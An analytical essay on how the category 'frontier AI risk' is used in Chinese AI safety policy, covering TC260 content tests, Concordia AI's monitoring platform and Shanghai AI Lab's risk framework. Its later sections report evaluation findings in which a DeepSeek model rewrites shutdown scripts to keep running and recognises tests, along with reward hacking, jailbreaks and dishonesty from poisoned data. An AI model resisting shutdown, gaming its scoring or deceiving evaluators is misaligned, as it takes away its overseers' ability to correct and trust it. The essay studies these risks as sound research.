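# "Frontier AI risk" as a category in Chinese AI safety discourse

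## What "AI safety" means in Chinese, and what the content rules test

"Frontier AI risk" (前沿人工智能风险) is a category in Chinese discussion of AI safety. It covers severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or from narrower systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The harm can come from misuse, when people deliberately use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or from loss of control, when an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily correct. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI (安远AI) has used the category in its reports on China since October 2023. It needed a separate category because most Chinese AI rules deal with other things, chiefly the political acceptability of a chatbot's output and the handling of data, and the ordinary Chinese term for "AI safety" covers these as well as frontier risk.

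Concordia is a social enterprise that advises on AI safety and governance. It is also deputy chief expert on a safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry association. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #1*, Concordia describes itself as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". But it discloses in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

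### One word for safety and security

The ordinary term is 人工智能安全. Its first four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the last two, 安全 (ānquán), can mean either "safety" or "security".

Under Article 4 of a draft AI law that Chinese scholars have proposed, the state "assures the safety of AI", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This wording means the state promises to protect people from AI, for instance from a model that gives dangerous medical advice. With "security" in place of "safety", the state would promise to protect AI from people, for instance from hackers who steal a model or corrupt its training data. An agency could fully protect AI systems from hackers and still fail to protect people from harmful AI advice. CSET's translator chose between "safety" and "security" case by case, and added a note to warn readers.

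Authors and translators can also disagree about whether to use "security" or "safety" in English. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued a document on generative AI. The committee's own English title, printed on the Chinese title page, is *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). CSET published its translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), reasoning that the document mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

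Concordia AI instead uses "safety" to mean protection against harm that AI can cause, including misuse, and "security" to mean protection of AI systems against attack. It would therefore class a chemist's use of a chatbot to design a nerve agent as a safety problem, while CSET would class it as a security problem. Even in English, then, the two words are ambiguous, and naming the specific dangers is clearer than using either one.

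Chinese regulators also use 安全 to mean content security, which is keeping prohibited or politically unacceptable material out of a model's training data and output. Neither "safety" nor "security" suggests this third sense in English, and readers of policy documents often have to infer from context which sense applies. For example, when a Communist Party plenum called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in July 2024, the phrase appeared in a section on public security and public safety, and an expert interviewed by the China Media Project took it to mean public safety rather than content safety.

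The term's looseness has fed a dispute about how far Chinese and Western concerns overlap. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that the term has started to include international concerns such as existential risk. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) reports his view and warns against assuming that the two sides have converged. Both may be right, because the term can expand to cover new dangers while officials keep testing for the old ones, and TC260's document is a fairly clear example.

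### The 2023 rules on generative AI

Concordia introduced its category three months after China issued its main rules on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) with six other central bodies on 10 July. The measures took effect on 15 August and apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company or university that develops a model and keeps it in-house.

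Under Article 4, providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, advocates terrorism or promotes ethnic hatred, along with obscenity and fake information. They must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and work to make output more accurate. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities.

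Article 17 requires providers whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia writes in *AI Policy in China* that developers submit their models to an algorithm registry and assess themselves in the process. Concordia AI counted at least 117 registered generative AI products by March 2024, with Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Zhipu AI's ChatGLM among the first.

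A service needs the assessment if it could influence public opinion, regardless of how capable its model is or whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A company therefore has to file a modest public chatbot, but not a far stronger model that it uses only for its own research.

### What TC260 told companies to test

The interim measures contain no test procedure. TC260 published one on 29 February 2024, after releasing a preliminary draft in October 2023. The drafters included state bodies, such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and many of the companies that would have to pass it: Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Zhipu AI and Ant Group.

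An appendix lists 31 harms in five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values", from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system to spreading false information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or breach of privacy.
- The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

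A sample passes if it contains none of the 31.

Before training, a provider samples each source of data and must not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy". It then tests the assembled training data (the "corpus"), and after that the model.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus, by hand | 4,000 items drawn at random | 96% free of listed harms |
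| Training corpus, with keywords and classification models | 10% of the corpus | 98% free of listed harms |
| Model's answers, by hand, by keyword and by classification model | 1,000 questions for each method | 90% free of listed harms each time |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

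The provider writes the test questions itself. Its main bank should hold at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination harms and at least 20 for each of the other harms, and should be updated monthly. The last row of the table is there to stop a provider from passing by making its model refuse all sensitive questions. The questions for that row have to cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model must answer nearly all of them.

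These thresholds suit the harms on the list. With 4,000 random items and a 96% pass mark, up to 160 items can fail, and the sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points, so the test gives a good estimate of how much of a corpus is prohibited material. It is poor at finding rare items. If one item in 100,000 held usable instructions for making a pathogen, a sample of 4,000 would miss all such items about 96% of the time, and a single hit would count as only one of the 160 permitted failures. A model can also pass the test of answers while producing a listed harm in one answer out of ten, which is too lenient a standard for help with a nerve agent.

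The document is a TC260 "technical document" (技术文件), not a law, regulation or national standard. The national standard came only in 2025, although Concordia AI calls this earlier document China's "first national standard on generative AI security". TC260 does describe its contents as requirements that "providers must follow", and the filing process gives that language weight. Companies that file a service are to assess it by TC260's methods and submit the report, and regulators can use the document as a reference in judging the result. SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, accordingly treats it as the yardstick for the Article 17 assessment. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it fails some provisions, it explains why, and the report concludes that it has "partially met" the requirements.

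### One sentence on long-term risks

Both parts of the frontier risk category, loss of control and misuse, appear in a single sentence of the document's general provisions. TC260 tells providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. They should be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

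No test accompanies the sentence on self-replication and weapons. It is in Chapter 4, and the assessment covers Chapters 5 to 8, so a company never has to report what it did about these risks. The list of 31 harms doesn't include them by name either. A tester could ask about nerve agents under "promotion of terrorism" or the endangerment of others' health, but doesn't have to.

Concordia has argued from the start that regulators could use the registry and the security reviews for other purposes. The summary of its October 2023 report, reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, describes them as tools "currently not used to mitigate frontier AI risks" that officials could adapt. Ng suggests, for example, that regulators worried about biological weapons could ask developers to cover the subject in their self-assessments. This is plausible and would not require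 a new institution. But regulators would also have to make the harder changes of setting a much stricter pass mark and reaching the models that companies keep in-house, which the interim measures do not cover.

### The content rules since 2024

In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a successor to TC260's document, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Unlike its predecessor, it is a national standard, though a voluntary one, and it has been in force since 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 harms and the sample of 4,000 items with a 96% pass mark, but now applies that test to each type of data (text, images, audio, video). The list of harms and the test methods have moved to appendices marked "for reference", while the 90% pass mark for a model's answers is in the main text. The standard also now requires providers to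 inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

The standard no longer includes the sentence on long-term risks. Ng had already noticed its absence from the first draft in May 2024. TC260 addressed those risks separately in its AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's second version as combining newer worries, such as loss of control, with the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

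Meanwhile the content rules have grown. Concordia AI reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that regulators have written rules for AI companions, including a complete ban on virtual partners for minors. In a July 2026 digest, the advocacy group Human Rights in China cites a study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in the technical standards for generative AI (HRIC, 2026). The group also questioned Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched that month. The model suggested changing the subject when asked to evaluate Xi Jinping or to explain what happened on 4 June 1989, but gave a direct and detailed reply when asked to evaluate Donald Trump. A handful of questions cannot show how a model behaves in general, but one would expect these replies from a company that tests for the harms at the top of TC260's list.

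### Where "frontier AI" came from

Concordia took the scope of its category from Britain. Its first newsletter, written before the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, already promised a focus on "extreme risks from frontier AI models". *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, officially defined frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In 2023 that meant mainly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. The definition has no fixed threshold, so a model can stop qualifying because others improve.

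The paper, which was not a statement of government policy, left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Concordia understood the summit's scope as wider, and also counts narrow systems in dangerous fields as frontier AI.

Wu Zhaohui, then China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the summit's opening plenary about keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries a stronger voice. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which, in Concordia AI's summary, called for "an inclusive global dialogue" and continued "research on frontier AI safety". By signing, the Chinese government endorsed a text that used the English phrase "frontier AI". China and France referred approvingly to the declaration in a joint statement on AI in May 2024. The effect within China was harder to see, as Concordia's review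 of the six months to May 2024 found no new binding Chinese regulation on frontier AI.

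## How Concordia AI defines, applies and measures frontier AI risk

In its May 2024 report, Concordia AI defined the category with a chart that places AI systems on two axes. One runs from narrow to general AI and the other from less to more potential harm, which gives four corners:

| | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| **More potential harm** | Narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as bioengineering models | Highly capable foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks), such as GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and anything more advanced |
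| **Less potential harm** | Low-risk narrow systems, such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold | Weaker foundation models, such as GPT-3 |

"Frontier AI" refers to the systems in the top row, which have high potential harm, whether they are narrow or general. For general models, capability in effect serves as a proxy for harm. Narrow systems have to be judged case by case, and the judgements are debatable. For example, AlphaFold is in the low-risk corner with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, although predicting protein shapes is fairly close to the bioengineering work in the corner above.

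The chart also sets a low threshold, at GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. By May 2024, GPT-3.5 was well behind the best models, so it would hardly have met the British test of matching the most advanced models of the day. If Concordia kept this threshold, the category would now include nearly every chatbot on the market.

The second half of the definition concerns kinds of harm. Concordia excludes lethal autonomous weapons, as well as the security of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the security of its data, and the physical security of the buildings where developers work on it. It includes two topics that it admits could count as "security". One is misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons. The other is robustness to adversarial attack, meaning how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it misbehave, such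 as "jailbreaks", which get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. The category is therefore much wider than loss of control, and someone who doesn't believe AI could go rogue can still work on frontier AI risk, for example by blocking jailbreaks about nerve agents.

### Sorting five cases

| Case | Frontier AI risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a politically banned answer | No | Content security |
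| Hackers steal a model's weights | No | Security of weights |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Yes | Misuse |
| A weapon selects and attacks targets by itself | No | Military use |
| An AI agent copies itself to other computers without permission | Yes | Loss of control |

Only the pathogen is straightforward.

Concordia AI doesn't list content security among its exclusions from frontier AI risk, but it excludes the topic in practice by describing Chinese standards and benchmarks as focused on content rather than on frontier safety. Some speech still falls within the category. Concordia lists misinformation among the "frontier AI safety risks" in joint declarations by Chinese and Western scientists, and by 2026 it was testing models for harmful manipulation. So a chatbot that covertly shifts the opinions of millions of users probably counts as a frontier risk, but one that gives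 a banned answer to a question about 4 June 1989 does not.

The theft of model weights is out of scope, even though someone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks, which are in scope as misuse. An analyst who followed the rules literally would count the attack but not the theft that made it possible. This exclusion keeps the subject manageable, but it is hard to defend on grounds of risk.

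Concordia AI excludes autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks, without suggesting that these weapons are harmless. It still covers some military matters. Its *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, counts the agreement between China and the United States on human control over nuclear weapons as a concrete result of their AI dialogue.

A self-replicating agent can count as a frontier AI risk whether it spreads on its own (loss of control) or on a criminal's orders (misuse). It is harder to decide whether its underlying model is capable enough for the category, since an ordinary computer worm also copies itself and can do great damage.

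### The Chinese phrase

Concordia's English reports use the term "frontier AI risks". The literal Chinese equivalent, 前沿人工智能风险, doesn't appear in the May 2024 report, which discusses the broader Chinese term 人工智能安全.

When Concordia lists a Chinese author under frontier AI risk, the label is Concordia's, and the author may never have used it. One of its examples is Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, because he wrote that artificial general intelligence could lead to the "extinction of humanity". His statement is good evidence of concern about the danger, but not that Chinese writers use the term "frontier AI risk".

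### Counting safety papers

Concordia AI uses the category to sort evidence about China, most clearly in its counts of research papers. It found an average of nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. It later put the average for 2024 at about 18. Concordia's newest figures, which EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports, cover single months, so they are less reliable evidence of a trend.

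| Period | Frontier safety papers a month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| 2024, to mid-December | About 18 |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The rate was steady throughout 2024, so Concordia wondered at the end of the year whether interest had levelled off, but six months later the count had doubled.

What counts as a frontier safety paper? Concordia takes papers and preprints to which Chinese authors made a substantial contribution, and only if they study frontier models, which mainly means large models or AI models for scientific research. It then sorts them by topic:

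- alignment, or making a model's behaviour beneficial;
- robustness;
- "systemic safety", which includes cyberattacks and scientific misuse;
- monitoring, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities and interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings.

Concordia selects papers by the model they study, so its count includes some work outside the frontier risk category and leaves out some work within it. Its systemic safety category includes watermarking and deepfake detection, which have little to do with pathogens or runaway agents. Its notable evaluation papers include FLAMES, a Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark that tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as for harmlessness. The rule also excludes many safety papers on smaller models, which Concordia acknowledges and gives as part of the reason interpretability looks so weak in its figures.

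The rule probably inflates the growth too. Chinese researchers were already doing internationally notable work on robustness in 2023, and a group that moved its attacks from a small image classifier to a chatbot would have entered the count without changing its subject. The figures are strong evidence that Chinese researchers increasingly study the safety of large models, but weaker evidence that they increasingly study severe harm. Individual papers are better evidence of work on severe harm than the total is. For example, one from Tianjin University introduced a benchmark that tests models for "power-seeking".

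Concordia's count of research groups also needs careful reading. It looks at the last two or three authors listed on each paper, who usually guided the work, and calls a group "key" if one of them has at least three frontier safety papers. The number of key groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, but only because Concordia had made its criteria stricter. By December 2024 there were 24, and the number of company laboratories among them had risen from two to five. The number of people with a record in the field did increase, but if the three papers can come from any point in a database that began in April 2023, some groups will have qualified just by continuing to publish at the same rate.

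Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its report and an interactive website on 14 July, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

### What regulators and companies test

Concordia AI reports that 302 generative AI systems had been registered by the end of 2024, but regulators had still not used the registration tests to assess frontier risks.

The tests that Chinese developers had made public by October 2023 also mostly covered truthfulness and toxic content. Seven months later, Concordia AI examined what three developers had disclosed about new models and found no testing for frontier risks. DeepSeek, for instance, had named alignment with human values as its ultimate objective, but its DeepSeek-V2 paper didn't discuss testing alignment on any safety benchmark.

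A much larger count in 2026 suggests that disclosure is still rare. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The review covers safety tests in general, so the share of models with a published test for frontier risks may well be smaller. Companies may also test in private, and a count of releases gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model.

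### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia now does some of this testing itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Concordia reasoned that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and nobody checks them, while one-off tests by outsiders can't show change over time.

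The platform covers four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. These follow the May 2024 definition closely, with misuse in three domains and loss of control in the fourth. The platform runs existing benchmarks, some of which measure what a model can do and others how well it refuses, resists attack or tells the truth. These are some of the results from the first report:

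| Benchmark | What it measures | Result, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful in cyberattacks | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting software flaws | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking puzzles | Best score rose from 25 to 40 |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
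| LAB-Bench-SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, humans 79 |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% |
| StrongReject | Withstanding 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 |

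From such results the platform gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and a Risk Index for each domain. More capability means more risk, and more safety means less. Suppose, for illustration, that the index were simply

risk = capability × (1 − safety/100).

A strong model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90 would then have an index of 8. A weaker model with a capability of 50 and a safety score of 70 would have an index of 15, nearly twice as high. This is how the GPT and Claude families could have consistently low indices in 2025 despite being among the most capable. But this ranking depends on the safeguards working. With no safeguards, the indices would be 80 and 50, and the stronger model would be more dangerous.

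The headline finding in 2025 was that risk had risen sharply within a year, by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These are increases in the cumulative maximum, the highest risk index any model had reached so far, which can't fall even if every new model is safer than the last. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax did decline in the three misuse domains after an initial rise. The report's broader worry was that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

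In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that by the first quarter of the year safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and announced in August that the risk indices had risen "severalfold".

This can be read as a continuation of the previous year's 31% or 50% only if the old and new indices are known to use the same tests. In the formula above, if harder jailbreaks lowered the strong model's safety score by 50 points, its index would rise sixfold, from 8 to 48, even though the model hadn't changed. Concordia would have to run the older models through the new tests to show how much of a rise came from changes in the models.

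### How far the scores reflect real danger

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is its most detailed recent test of a single model. DeepSeek commissioned it two and a half years after the paper that discussed no safety benchmark. The assessment covers the platform's four domains and adds a fifth, harmful manipulation, so Concordia now tests for more than it did in 2025. It compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

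Benchmarks are best suited to comparing models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how testers infer a new model's relative risk by comparing its scores with those of models they have already evaluated. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best proprietary and the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) in all five domains. This is somewhat reassuring, because a would-be attacker could already get a stronger model, but it does not show whether the stronger models are safe. And if testers judge every release against the previous record, dangerous capabilities can increase substantially over time without any single release looking alarming.

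High scores also don't necessarily mean that a model can cause harm. The DeepSeek model can help people find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beats human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia concludes only that it "may reduce knowledge barriers" for certain tasks, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. This caution is right because someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which written questions don't measure. A better test would compare the performance of novices with and without the model in a real laboratory.

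Safety scores are even more sensitive to the way testers measure them. The two biology refusal tests in the table above are supposed to measure much the same thing, but 40% of models scored above 80% on one and 15% did on the other. In the DeepSeek assessment, safety performance fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model. Adding guardrails raised it again by 18.2 to 47.3 points. A company can put guardrails around a model that it runs on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave them off. An open-weight model therefore has at least two safety scores, one with guardrails and one without, and the lower one matters more for misuse. Even the lower score may overstate the model's safety, because Concordia tested it through an API (a connection to a running model), and an attacker with the weights could also retrain the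 model to stop refusing.

Loss of control is the hardest domain to measure. The 2025 report used honesty as a proxy because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. The link is reasonable but loose, since a model can give dishonest answers in a test and still be easy to switch off. The DeepSeek assessment tested shutdown directly. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. However, Concordia AI also found that the model often recognised that it was being tested on some typical benchmarks, including the one for shutdown resistance. This awareness might make it behave better than usual or play along with an obviously artificial scenario, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 40%. The model also had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, which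 limited its capacity to escape human control in practice.

DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but the two parties fixed the fee in advance regardless of the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. The published results include several that are unfavorable to the company, which suggests that these terms protected the assessment's independence. A commissioned test still depends on a developer's willingness to commission it, whereas Concordia chooses which models to include on its platform.

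The indices are thus useful for ranking models and spotting where safeguards lag behind capabilities. They can't show whether a model is too dangerous to release unless somebody decides in advance what level of danger is unacceptable, as Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to do with the "red lines" in their joint risk framework.

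## Use of the category by Chinese laboratories, companies and scholars

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, announced it at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. A year earlier he had proposed a "45-degree law", under which AI safety should improve in proportion to capability. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference describes the framework as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, so no company has to follow it.

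### How the framework draws its lines

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, where its developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone, it should suspend development or deployment until the risk falls.

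Analysts draw the lines by asking where the model runs (the deployment environment), who or what could cause harm with it (the threat source), and which of its abilities the harm depends on (the enabling capability). The threat source can be a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself, so the method covers both misuse and loss of control. The same ability can fall on either side of a line depending on where the model runs. For example, a model that writes working attack code is less dangerous behind a service that logs every request than on a stranger's own server.

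### Cyber offence as an example

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab applied the method to seven kinds of risk. For cyber offence, it imagined three settings: criminals using anonymous hosting, a botnet with more than 50 control nodes, and a state operation working from isolated servers with a private stock of undisclosed software flaws. The attackers range from people who want to hit more targets at lower cost to state-sponsored groups.

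The laboratory then measured capability. In one set of tests, an AI agent with a computer, hacking tools and internet access has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The tests include 40 professional-level challenges from the CyBench benchmark. They are designed around an attacker with some knowledge who uses the agent to exploit known flaws faster. This attacker resembles the criminals much more closely than the state operation, so a poor result is weak evidence about how much a model would help a team that already has secret flaws to exploit.

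The laboratory also gave each model a composite capability score, half from general benchmarks and half from benchmarks in the risk area. It first rescaled every result:

rescaled result = (model's result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result).

On a test of graduate-level science, for example, the lowest result was 25.2 and the highest was 77.8. DeepSeek-R1 got 69.7, which becomes 0.85. If the laboratory had added a model that got 95, DeepSeek-R1 would have dropped to 0.64 with the same test result. The composite score can therefore rank a group of models, but it can't show how close any of them is to a fixed threshold.

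No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence in July 2025. The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), expanded the tests of autonomous attacks to 32 environments. Models solved the easier capture-the-flag challenges but still failed when a task needed long planning or complex reverse engineering, and they rarely recovered from a first mistake. By August 2026, a Chinese company was withholding a model because of its hacking ability.

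### Results for the seven risk areas

The 2025 report covers 18 models, eight of them Chinese and all eight from DeepSeek or Alibaba. None crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Matching domain on Concordia's original monitoring platform |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line | Cyber offence |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | Biological risks, chemical risks |
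| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | None |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Loss of control |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model past the yellow line | Loss of control |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Loss of control |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | None |

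The clearest warning was about persuasion, which Concordia's platform did not monitor at first. The two lists of risks have since converged. Version 2.0 of the framework, from July 2026, has red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Concordia used the same five domains when it assessed DeepSeek's model that year.

The older list does have the advantage of splitting loss of control into three parts. Self-replication depends mainly on what a model can do, while deception also depends on what it tends to do. A single score for loss of control can hide the fact that an honest model is very good at copying itself.

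In the update, Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models in five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. Eight of the models came from six Chinese companies, not including DeepSeek. In one experiment, contaminating only 1–5% of the training data with bad data from one subject was enough to make a model dishonest in others. In another, a new training method cut the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36%. The models were persuaded by other models, so this is weak evidence that human users can be protected. Safety reminders gave only superficial protection to agents that build up their own memories and tools.

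The update's overview table no longer has a column for risk zones. This is a loss because the zones turned a test result into advice on whether to deploy a model.

### What companies have promised

The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) published its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, signed by 17 companies. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, secure their data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and advance "frontier AI safety research". The last promise mentioned agents and embodied AI, such as robots.

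In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, released a new version. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, led the work. The security news site Secrss reprinted CAICT's announcement with the full text. The announcement says the new version adds the prevention of 前沿人工智能安全风险, Concordia's Chinese term with only 安全 (safety or security) inserted. But the commitment itself refers to risks in "frontier fields" (前沿领域), which is vaguer and could include fields of science as well as kinds of AI. It also drops the mention of agents and embodied AI.

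Under the sixth commitment, companies are now to assess how people could misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". None of the seven commitments mentions loss of control or names a weapon. The drafters are unlikely to have overlooked weapons, since CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Shanghai AI Laboratory also helped present the commitments, at the same conference where it announced its framework of red lines.

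Companies have to set their own "risk baselines", but the text does not require them to withhold a model that fails to meet them. A company could choose a baseline that every model would meet and still keep its promise. Under the commitment on testing, developers of large models are to concentrate on general abilities and on uses such as education, medicine and finance, which a company could do without testing its model's knowledge of pathogens.

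Five companies joined in 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, so any leading developer that had not joined by December still had not joined by July. CAICT and the AIIA also published summaries of 43 common practices online, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what individual companies do.

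### What companies have done

Few Chinese companies have published rules for their most dangerous models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluator METR, compares the policies of 12 companies as of 2025. The list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. Unlike the Chinese commitments, these policies typically specify a capability that would pose a severe risk and what the company will do if a model reaches it.

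In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot AI's Kimi was curbing cyber offence. It also described how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking, in which agents earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

These steps provide quite different evidence. Moonshot's curbs on cyber offence directly address misuse, whatever the company calls them. DeepSeek's work is relevant to loss of control, but the company would have a commercial reason to do it anyway, since customers don't want an agent that fakes its results. The existence of a safety department doesn't show whether it works on pathogens or spends all its time on content security.

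The best evidence about Alibaba comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tested six of Alibaba's models in 2025 and two more in the 2026 update. These outside tests give the public some information about the models, but they don't show that Alibaba tests for the same risks itself or would delay a release over a bad result.

### The GLM-5.3 release

In August 2026, Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, warned that it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners got the model first, followed by wider access and then the release of the full weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Zhipu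 also published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A two-week delay can help defenders if they use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Extra safety training helps less, because an attacker with the weights can often undo it. Z.ai's delay was therefore a real but temporary measure against misuse, and the company couldn't take the weights back after releasing them.

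Z.ai and Concordia published guidance for such releases in November 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt the three-part analysis to models that anyone can download:

- The deployment environment can be any computer, so the developer can no longer monitor use or cut off an attacker.
- The threat source includes people with little skill, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and share the result with everyone else.
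- The relevant capability is the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights with further training, which may be well above what the released model will do.

They add a fourth element, societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. The same hacking ability could therefore be acceptable in a country that patches its software quickly and unacceptable in one that doesn't. This is a sensible description of risk but an awkward rule for releases, since the weights go to every country at once.

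Developers can give models in the green zone a full open release, but should stage or restrict the release of those in the yellow zone and suspend the release of those in the red zone. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each element, and they accept that different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model. This leaves a developer under commercial pressure some room to classify its own model as yellow rather than red. Tse and colleagues also cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a suitable staged release, but three of them work for Z.ai, so their assessment is not independent.

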